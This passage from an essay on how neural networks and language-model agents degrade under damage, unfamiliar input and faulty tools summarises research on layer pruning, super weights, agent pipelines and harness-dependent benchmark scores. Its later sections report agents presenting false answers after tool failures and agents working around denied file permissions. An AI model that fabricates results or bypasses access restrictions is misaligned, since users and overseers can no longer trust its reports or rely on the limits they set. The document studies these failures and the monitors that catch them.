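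### Fluent text and broken reasoning

Most of these tests ask for a short answer. Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning first, and that reasoning is much easier to disrupt. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) cites earlier studies in which researchers removed 20 to 30 per cent of a model's layers with little effect on perplexity or answers to simple questions. The new experiments measured how much two reasoning models, s1.1-7B and Qwen3-8B, gained from thinking for longer. That gain broke down when very few layers were removed. Letting a damaged model make several separate attempts at a problem still helped somewhat.

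This may be partly because small errors accumulate. Suppose a model has to get every step right and damage raises its error rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent per step.

| Chance of an error at each step | Right after 1 step | Right after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 82% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 13% |

The figures are invented, and real models sometimes correct their own mistakes. But the example shows how the same damage can look graceful in a test of short answers and disastrous in a test of long ones. The damage can also affect specific skills that reasoning depends on. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that models with missing layers had trouble with arithmetic and keeping track of parentheses.

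*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes reasoning models that got stuck in loops after researchers removed some of their weights, the learned connection strengths, rather than whole layers. Some of the models had already reached the correct answer but kept writing without giving it as their final answer. These responses scored zero because the researchers counted a response as correct only if it gave a final answer. Like the stroke patients who can write but not read, the models had lost one ability and kept others, but they needed the lost ability to give an answer. Software around the model could perhaps detect the loop and ask for a conclusion.

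### One weight among billions

Changing a single weight can ruin a large language model's output. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting one of LLaMA2-13B's 13 billion weights to its value before training raised the model's perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. Treating all 32,000 entries in the model's vocabulary as equally likely would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the damaged model predicted text worse than random guessing. Multiplying the same weight by four made the model write nonsense. Changing the weight at the same position in the previous layer had no such effect.

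In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues located similar "super weights" in several other models. They found that such a weight produces one extremely large value, which the residual connections carry through the rest of the model. The connections that let information bypass a missing layer therefore also make all the later layers depend on this one value.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeats the experiment on five models, using the super weight positions from the paper by Yu's team. Setting those weights to zero ruined the language of all five.

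| Model | Perplexity after the change | Accuracy on easy science questions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3,663 times as high | 27.0%, close to guessing |
| OLMo-7B | About 4,400 times as high | 60.5%, down from 73.3% |

OLMo-7B still got most of the science questions right even though it could barely predict text. It only had to rank four given answers, so a multiple-choice score alone would have hidden most of the damage.

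In five more models, the researchers chose weights by size instead, and setting these to zero had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, which would mean that training a large network does not always produce this weakness. Alternatively, size may be a poor way to find super weights.

Tests that average over random deletions can easily miss weights like these. Someone who deletes 1 per cent of a model's weights at random will miss any particular weight 99 times out of 100, and may conclude that the model degrades gracefully. Once engineers know where a critical weight is, they can protect it with little effort by keeping a spare copy and checking it regularly. Protecting a hand-written decision module takes more work, because someone has to write a fallback for it.

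### Intact networks and unfamiliar input

A network with all its parts can still fail when the input changes. Suppose the network in the rose and steak example is given the sight pattern +1, −1, +1, −1, which belongs to no object it has learned and differs from the rose in only two of the four units. The undamaged network responds at full strength with the smell +1, −1, +1, −1. That smell also belongs to nothing it has learned, but nothing in the output distinguishes it from a real memory. McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN's cholera advice therefore applies to this network of 16 connections too. Damage, by contrast, weakened the response to a familiar object but left it recognisable.

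For much of the 2010s, image classifiers had a similar problem with pictures unlike their training data, and how bad it was depended greatly on that data. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared a standard classifier with CLIP, a model they trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. They chose versions that were equally accurate on ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train the standard classifier.

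| Test pictures | Standard classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The two models tie on ordinary photographs, but on sketches the standard classifier loses two thirds of its accuracy and CLIP loses about a fifth. Claims about the limits of learning that rest on the brittleness of standard image classifiers are therefore out of date. However, CLIP's training data probably contained many sketches, so its better score may partly reflect a wider scope rather than a gentler decline outside that scope. The same doubt applies to language models, which are trained on so much text that testers struggle to find questions certain to be new to them.

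One way around this is to alter familiar questions. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered difficult competition problems. Some changes left the original method of solution intact, and others made a similar-looking problem that needed a different method. The second kind lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1-mini by about 16 percentage points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by about 13. This was partly because the new problems were harder, but the models also sometimes applied the familiar method where it no longer worked. Both models date from 2024 and have long had successors, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The method is still useful because testers can write new variations for each generation of models.

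*PragWorld* (2025) combines changed input with damage. Its developers made minimal changes to conversations, such as swapping a variable or altering a logical connective, and tested whether language models could still keep track of them. They then switched off part of one layer at a time in Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft. Accuracy fell when they did this to layers 2, 9 or 16, but rose for seven other layers. The developers suggest that those seven contained shortcuts that were misleading in this test. The same layers may be useful for other tasks, so this result is not a reason to delete them. It does show that a single model's resistance to damage can differ from its resistance to unfamiliar input, since removing a part improved the answers here.

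### What training can add

Training affects which parts of a network matter, sometimes by accident. When Hinton and Shallice removed some of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the network still read 75 per cent of the foods correctly but no more than 34 per cent of the words in any other category. They trained a second copy from different random starting strengths, and the same damage did not spare the foods. Plaut and Shallice report that both copies had the same design and words, yet testing only one would have revealed little about the weak points of the other.

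Developers can also deliberately train networks to tolerate missing parts. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They intended it to stop networks from memorising their examples, but it also discourages units from relying on particular other units. Angela Fan, Edouard Grave and Armand Joulin extended the idea to whole layers in 2019. They skipped layers at random while training a language model, and could then remove some of them permanently with limited loss and no retraining. Like the method that teaches walking robots to cope with locked motors, this training covers only the kinds of fault it includes. Skipping layers does not train a model to handle a corrupted weight or an unfamiliar question.

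A damaged network can also be retrained, an option most hand-written systems lack. In *PragWorld*, further training reduced the influence of Phi-3.5's misleading layers. Retraining works less well for the long reasoning that layer removal disrupts. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* describes a performance gap there that remains under realistic limits on further training. Retraining also requires someone to notice the damage, supply suitable examples and pay for the computing time. Like XCON with a missing rule, a deployed language model with a missing layer does not repair itself.

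## Language-model agents in hand-built pipelines

A company that wants a language model to do office work usually writes software around the model instead of changing its weights. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Much of an agent's explicit design is in the surrounding software, called the scaffold or, by many developers, the harness. Developers write the prompt, define the tools (the programs the model can call), and specify the exact form of each request and reply. They write parsers that turn the model's text into requests, and they decide what the agent keeps in memory when a conversation gets long. Some also fix the order of the steps or divide the job among several agents.

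### An order for desk lamps

Suppose a shop wants 500 desk lamps in stock and has 380, on three shelves that hold 150, 130 and 100. The manager asks an agent to order the difference. In this invented pipeline:

1. The prompt describes two tools, one for looking up stock and one for placing orders.
2. The model asks for the lamp's stock record, and a parser turns its request into a database query.
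3. The database returns one row per shelf. A few lines of code add up the field called "units" and store the total.
4. The model subtracts the total from 500 and tells a second agent to order 120 lamps.
5. The second agent places the order and reports to the manager.

| What the stock tool does | What happens next | Lamps ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | The code finds 380 lamps | 120 |
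| Times out once | A retry rule repeats the query | 120 |
| Renames "units" to "quantity" | The code finds no "units" and records zero | 500 |
| Returns only two of the three rows | The code adds 150 and 130 | 220 |

Without a retry rule, the result of the timeout would depend on the model, which might try again, report the problem or guess. The new field name breaks the hand-written code, though the model would probably have interpreted "quantity" correctly if it had been given the rows. Giving it the rows would help less with the missing shelf, because 280 lamps is as believable as 380. The second agent can't catch the mistake either, since it receives only an instruction to order 220. One more line of code could compare the number of rows with the number of shelves, but only if somebody had thought to add it.

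### Visible and invisible faults

Several research groups tested agents in 2026 by tampering with the replies from their tools. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. In each faulty trial, a tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a wrong value in the usual format. Some wrong values were numbers off by 20 to 60 per cent.

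The agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8 per cent of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the tool had worked. If they would have raised those false alarms anyway, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction in

(58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 44 per cent

of the remaining trials. For explicit errors, the same calculation gives 88 per cent.

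Most of these faults did little lasting harm. Kraishan compared the files, bookings and other records at the end of each trial with those from a run without a fault. Two runs of the same task without faults matched 63.3 per cent of the time, because the models' choices are partly random. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, the figure was still about 60 per cent. Only a missing tool clearly lowered it, to 39.9 per cent. This is fairly graceful degradation, though the measure would not detect an agent repeating a wrong bank balance to the user, because the account would not have changed.

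In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found much steeper losses on tasks that took 5 to 15 tool calls. They made tools fail either once or permanently, either with an error message or by returning wrong data. An agent could succeed by retrying, switching to another tool or, if no alternative existed, stopping cleanly. Each model did the tasks with a standard prompt and with one that warned about tool failures.

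| Tasks completed | No fault | Error, once | Error, permanent | Wrong data, once | Wrong data, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| The same, with warning | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| The same, with warning | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

With the warning, Claude recovered almost completely from errors that occurred once. Both models also handled wrong data much better, but still completed far fewer tasks than with working tools. Kraishan, by contrast, found no measurable benefit from a prompt instruction to check each result. That test used only two closely related models, and a general instruction to check may be weaker than a warning that tools fail.

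Agents can accept a wrong value even when the error is easy to spot. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) asked five agents for India's latest population and replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion. The tool's reply included the year, but three agents presented the old count as current. The five agents passed 92 per cent of the tests across 40 scenarios with tool errors, but only 48 per cent across 40 scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. Mazumder and Lia wrote the second group of scenarios themselves, so the size of the gap depends partly on how difficult they made those scenarios.

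### How often agents give a false answer

An agent that misses a fault may still say that it is unsure, so researchers also have to grade its final answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) grades the final answers from 2,100 runs on 30 tasks that use real files and databases and a local web server.

| Model | Correct | False answer | Reported failure or gave no result |
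|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but its failures were more dangerous because about half of its unsuccessful runs ended in a false answer, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek-V4's. Comparing only their success rates would miss this difference.

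The researchers call all false answers fabrications, but some involve no invention. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their total, $32,000, as the company's whole revenue, which was actually $48,750. False answers were most common after partial results, at 38.3 per cent of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agent had no partial data to misread, yet 15.3 per cent of runs ended in a false answer. That figure is a better estimate of how often agents invent answers, although some may have found another source and misread it.

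Agents that kept retrying a failed call gave false answers less often. When a lasting fault produced a visible error, agents that repeated the call three or more times gave a false answer in 7.0 per cent of runs. The rate was 20.7 per cent among agents that repeated it at most once or never saw an error. Most false answers came from agents that accepted the first reply and carried on.

Written reasoning seems to help. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without it, false answers rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Kraishan's results appear to conflict with this, because models trained to reason at length noticed faults less often than ordinary models, by 9.3 percentage points. The reasoning models changed their next action more often and recovered about equally often. But Kraishan judged whether agents had noticed a fault by what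 they wrote, so a model that spotted a fault in its private reasoning and did not mention it would have counted as missing it. Kaynar and colleagues also compared the same models with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models with different training.

### Checks and workarounds

Ordinary code can catch some false answers. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that checked whether the answer's main figures appeared in the tools' output and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had received. A stronger language model also watched for agents that were going wrong. If a check failed, the agent had one chance to revise its answer. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and false ones fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent.

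An earlier version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer looked fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The code check worked better because it compared the answer with something outside the model. For the same reason, it did little about partial data. The false revenue figure would have passed because it matches the rows the agent received. With the full monitor, false answers after partial results fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent.

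Retry rules have a similar limit. In Mazumder and Lia's tests, retry rules raised the weakest agent's pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but its pass rate with stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10. Repeating a query does not help if the database returns the same old figure.

A capable model can sometimes repair the fault itself. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on tasks with an unreadable file rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent, while the smaller Llama model's rose only from 0 to 4.2 per cent. Nobody had written a repair procedure for DeepSeek-V4 to follow. But such recovery is not always welcome. In *AgentCheck*, an agent that was denied permission passed only if it reported the denial and did not work around it. An administrator may have locked a file by mistake or on purpose,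 and the error message is the same either way.

None of these experiments tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, so newer models may do better. But Zhu and colleagues found that fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success, which suggests that larger models alone will not close the gap quickly.

### Several agents working together

Some pipelines divide a job among agents with different roles, such as a programmer and a tester. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of such teams at work across seven systems and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories.

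| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for missing information, acting against stated reasoning | 32% |
| Checking the result | Stopping too early, incomplete or wrong checks | 24% |

To test the categories, the researchers compared the labels that different people gave to the same records, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

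κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The statistic κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two people agree 90 per cent of the time and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, κ is 0.8. The human annotators reached 0.88, which is high. People developed the categories from about 150 records, and a language model then labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. On systems and tasks not used to develop the categories, agreement was 0.79.

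These are shares of the failures that the annotators found, so they do not show how often such teams fail or whether a single agent would have done better. The "system design" category may also include failures caused by the model, because an agent that repeats a finished step may have been given a badly written role or may have ignored a good one. Cemri and colleagues improved the results of some systems by changing the roles or the workflow while keeping the same model, so at least some of the failures came from what people had written.

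Handing work from one agent to another adds failures that have little to do with the task. *AgentVerse*, a multi-agent system, starts by asking a model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case, in which AgentVerse ran on a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. More than half of the failures on two question sets, one in mathematics, happened because the model did not follow a required format, so the system never produced a final answer, even though a person could probably have read many of the replies.

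A fixed sequence of agents can also produce a confident answer from weak early work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which later agents did not check whether earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the sequence ended in a confident probability. In another case, agents that criticised one another's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. Agents that use the same model may also share its mistakes, which makes them less useful as checks on one another.

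### The same model in another scaffold

If hand-written scaffolds were generally brittle, moving a model from one to another should change its results a lot. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three programming scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also reran every model in at least one scaffold with nothing changed, to see how much scores vary by chance.

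In a typical comparison on the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks with four models, eight of twelve comparisons ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. No scaffold was consistently best.

The exceptions often came from small details. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others. Liu and Han link this gap to replies that hit a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a smaller mismatch, in which two scaffolds used a different copy of the program Node from the one the grading software used. In 13 of about 3,850 trials, an agent rebuilt a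 component with its own copy of Node, and the grader then crashed. A mistake that causes so few failures can go unnoticed for a long time.

Small tests can make scaffolds look more important than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved 10 of 15 customer-service tasks in one scaffold and 6 in another, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 11 to 13 on a rerun in an unchanged scaffold. Chance does not explain every difference, though. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of a set of programming tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. The kind of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models, and got values from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard,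 though the lower value is very uncertain.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent difference in scores between harnesses comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

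| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly matters.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had offered an explanation in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores,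 but ARC Prize's results for Astra fit this account.

These results measure how much a score depends on the scaffold. They do not test component failure, because both harnesses worked as designed and nobody disabled a part during a game. To test the damage claim, researchers would have to switch off the stored reasoning halfway through a game and see how much progress the model lost.

The gap bears on the scope claim. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it runs them in conditions they were not trained for. ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness anyway. Programming agents may depend less on retained reasoning because they can reread the files they have changed.

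People can easily misread scores that depend so much on the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, and acknowledges that TNW had repeated it. The two figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still eight times Sol's score.

### Less scaffolding, or narrower steps?

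Some developers want scaffolds to shrink as models improve, because every parser, role and fixed step adds an assumption that can be wrong. Sheldrake and Scheffler (2026) argue in *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* that increasingly complex harnesses add to the problem, since an outside controller always works from an outdated picture of the system it controls. They offer no experiments, and people would also have to design the new programming language into which they want to build the checks.

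The programming results better support the case for simplicity. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5. In Liu and Han's comparison on the larger task set, mini-SWE-agent averaged within 0.2 points of Claude Code, a far more elaborate product. They also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold. With a fixed model, the releases brought no significant gain and nearly doubled the amount of text processed. However, a simple scaffold can also process more text than one with more tools. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 processed twice as much text per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi, which has more tools.

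Fixed steps have worked better with weaker models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent of a set of programming tasks with SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its actions, and 38.8 per cent with Agentless, which takes it through a fixed procedure. These figures come from the developers' reports, so the conditions may have differed.

Gowda (2026) provides a more direct test in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, using a program that edits 3D scenes on request. At first, each model had to work out which objects the user meant, which operation to apply, and what values to use. Gowda then had ordinary code find the objects and choose the operation whenever the request was unambiguous.

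| | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, model alone | 27% | 84% | 89% |
| All requests, with code | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Choosing the operation, model alone | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing the operation, with code | 86% | 86% | 86% |

With the code, a tiny model that had been nearly useless almost matched the best ones. Before the change, 51 of its 88 replies contained no readable operation, and afterwards every reply contained one. But the strongest models, which had always chosen the correct operation without the code, got 3 out of 22 wrong with it. Eight of the nine models that Gowda tested failed on the same three requests, a common-cause failure that a better model would not fix.

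Gowda tested only one program, which he had written himself, on ordinary requests with nothing broken. Most researchers who compared scaffolds also left the tools working, while those who broke tools usually kept the scaffold the same. *AgentCheck*, a partial exception, tested one Gemini model in two scaffolds under the same faults, and each version passed 96 of 120 scenarios. Both scaffolds were simple loops, so settling the dispute over fixed pipelines still requires testing the same model under the same faults in both a strict sequence of steps and a free-running agent.

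Gowda's method also works only if people have labelled every object in the scene. When the models had to name an unlabelled part themselves, their scores again depended on ability, ranging from 67 per cent for the smallest to 100 per cent for two of the largest. Someone would have to keep the labels correct as the scenes changed, just as XCON depended on correct descriptions of components.
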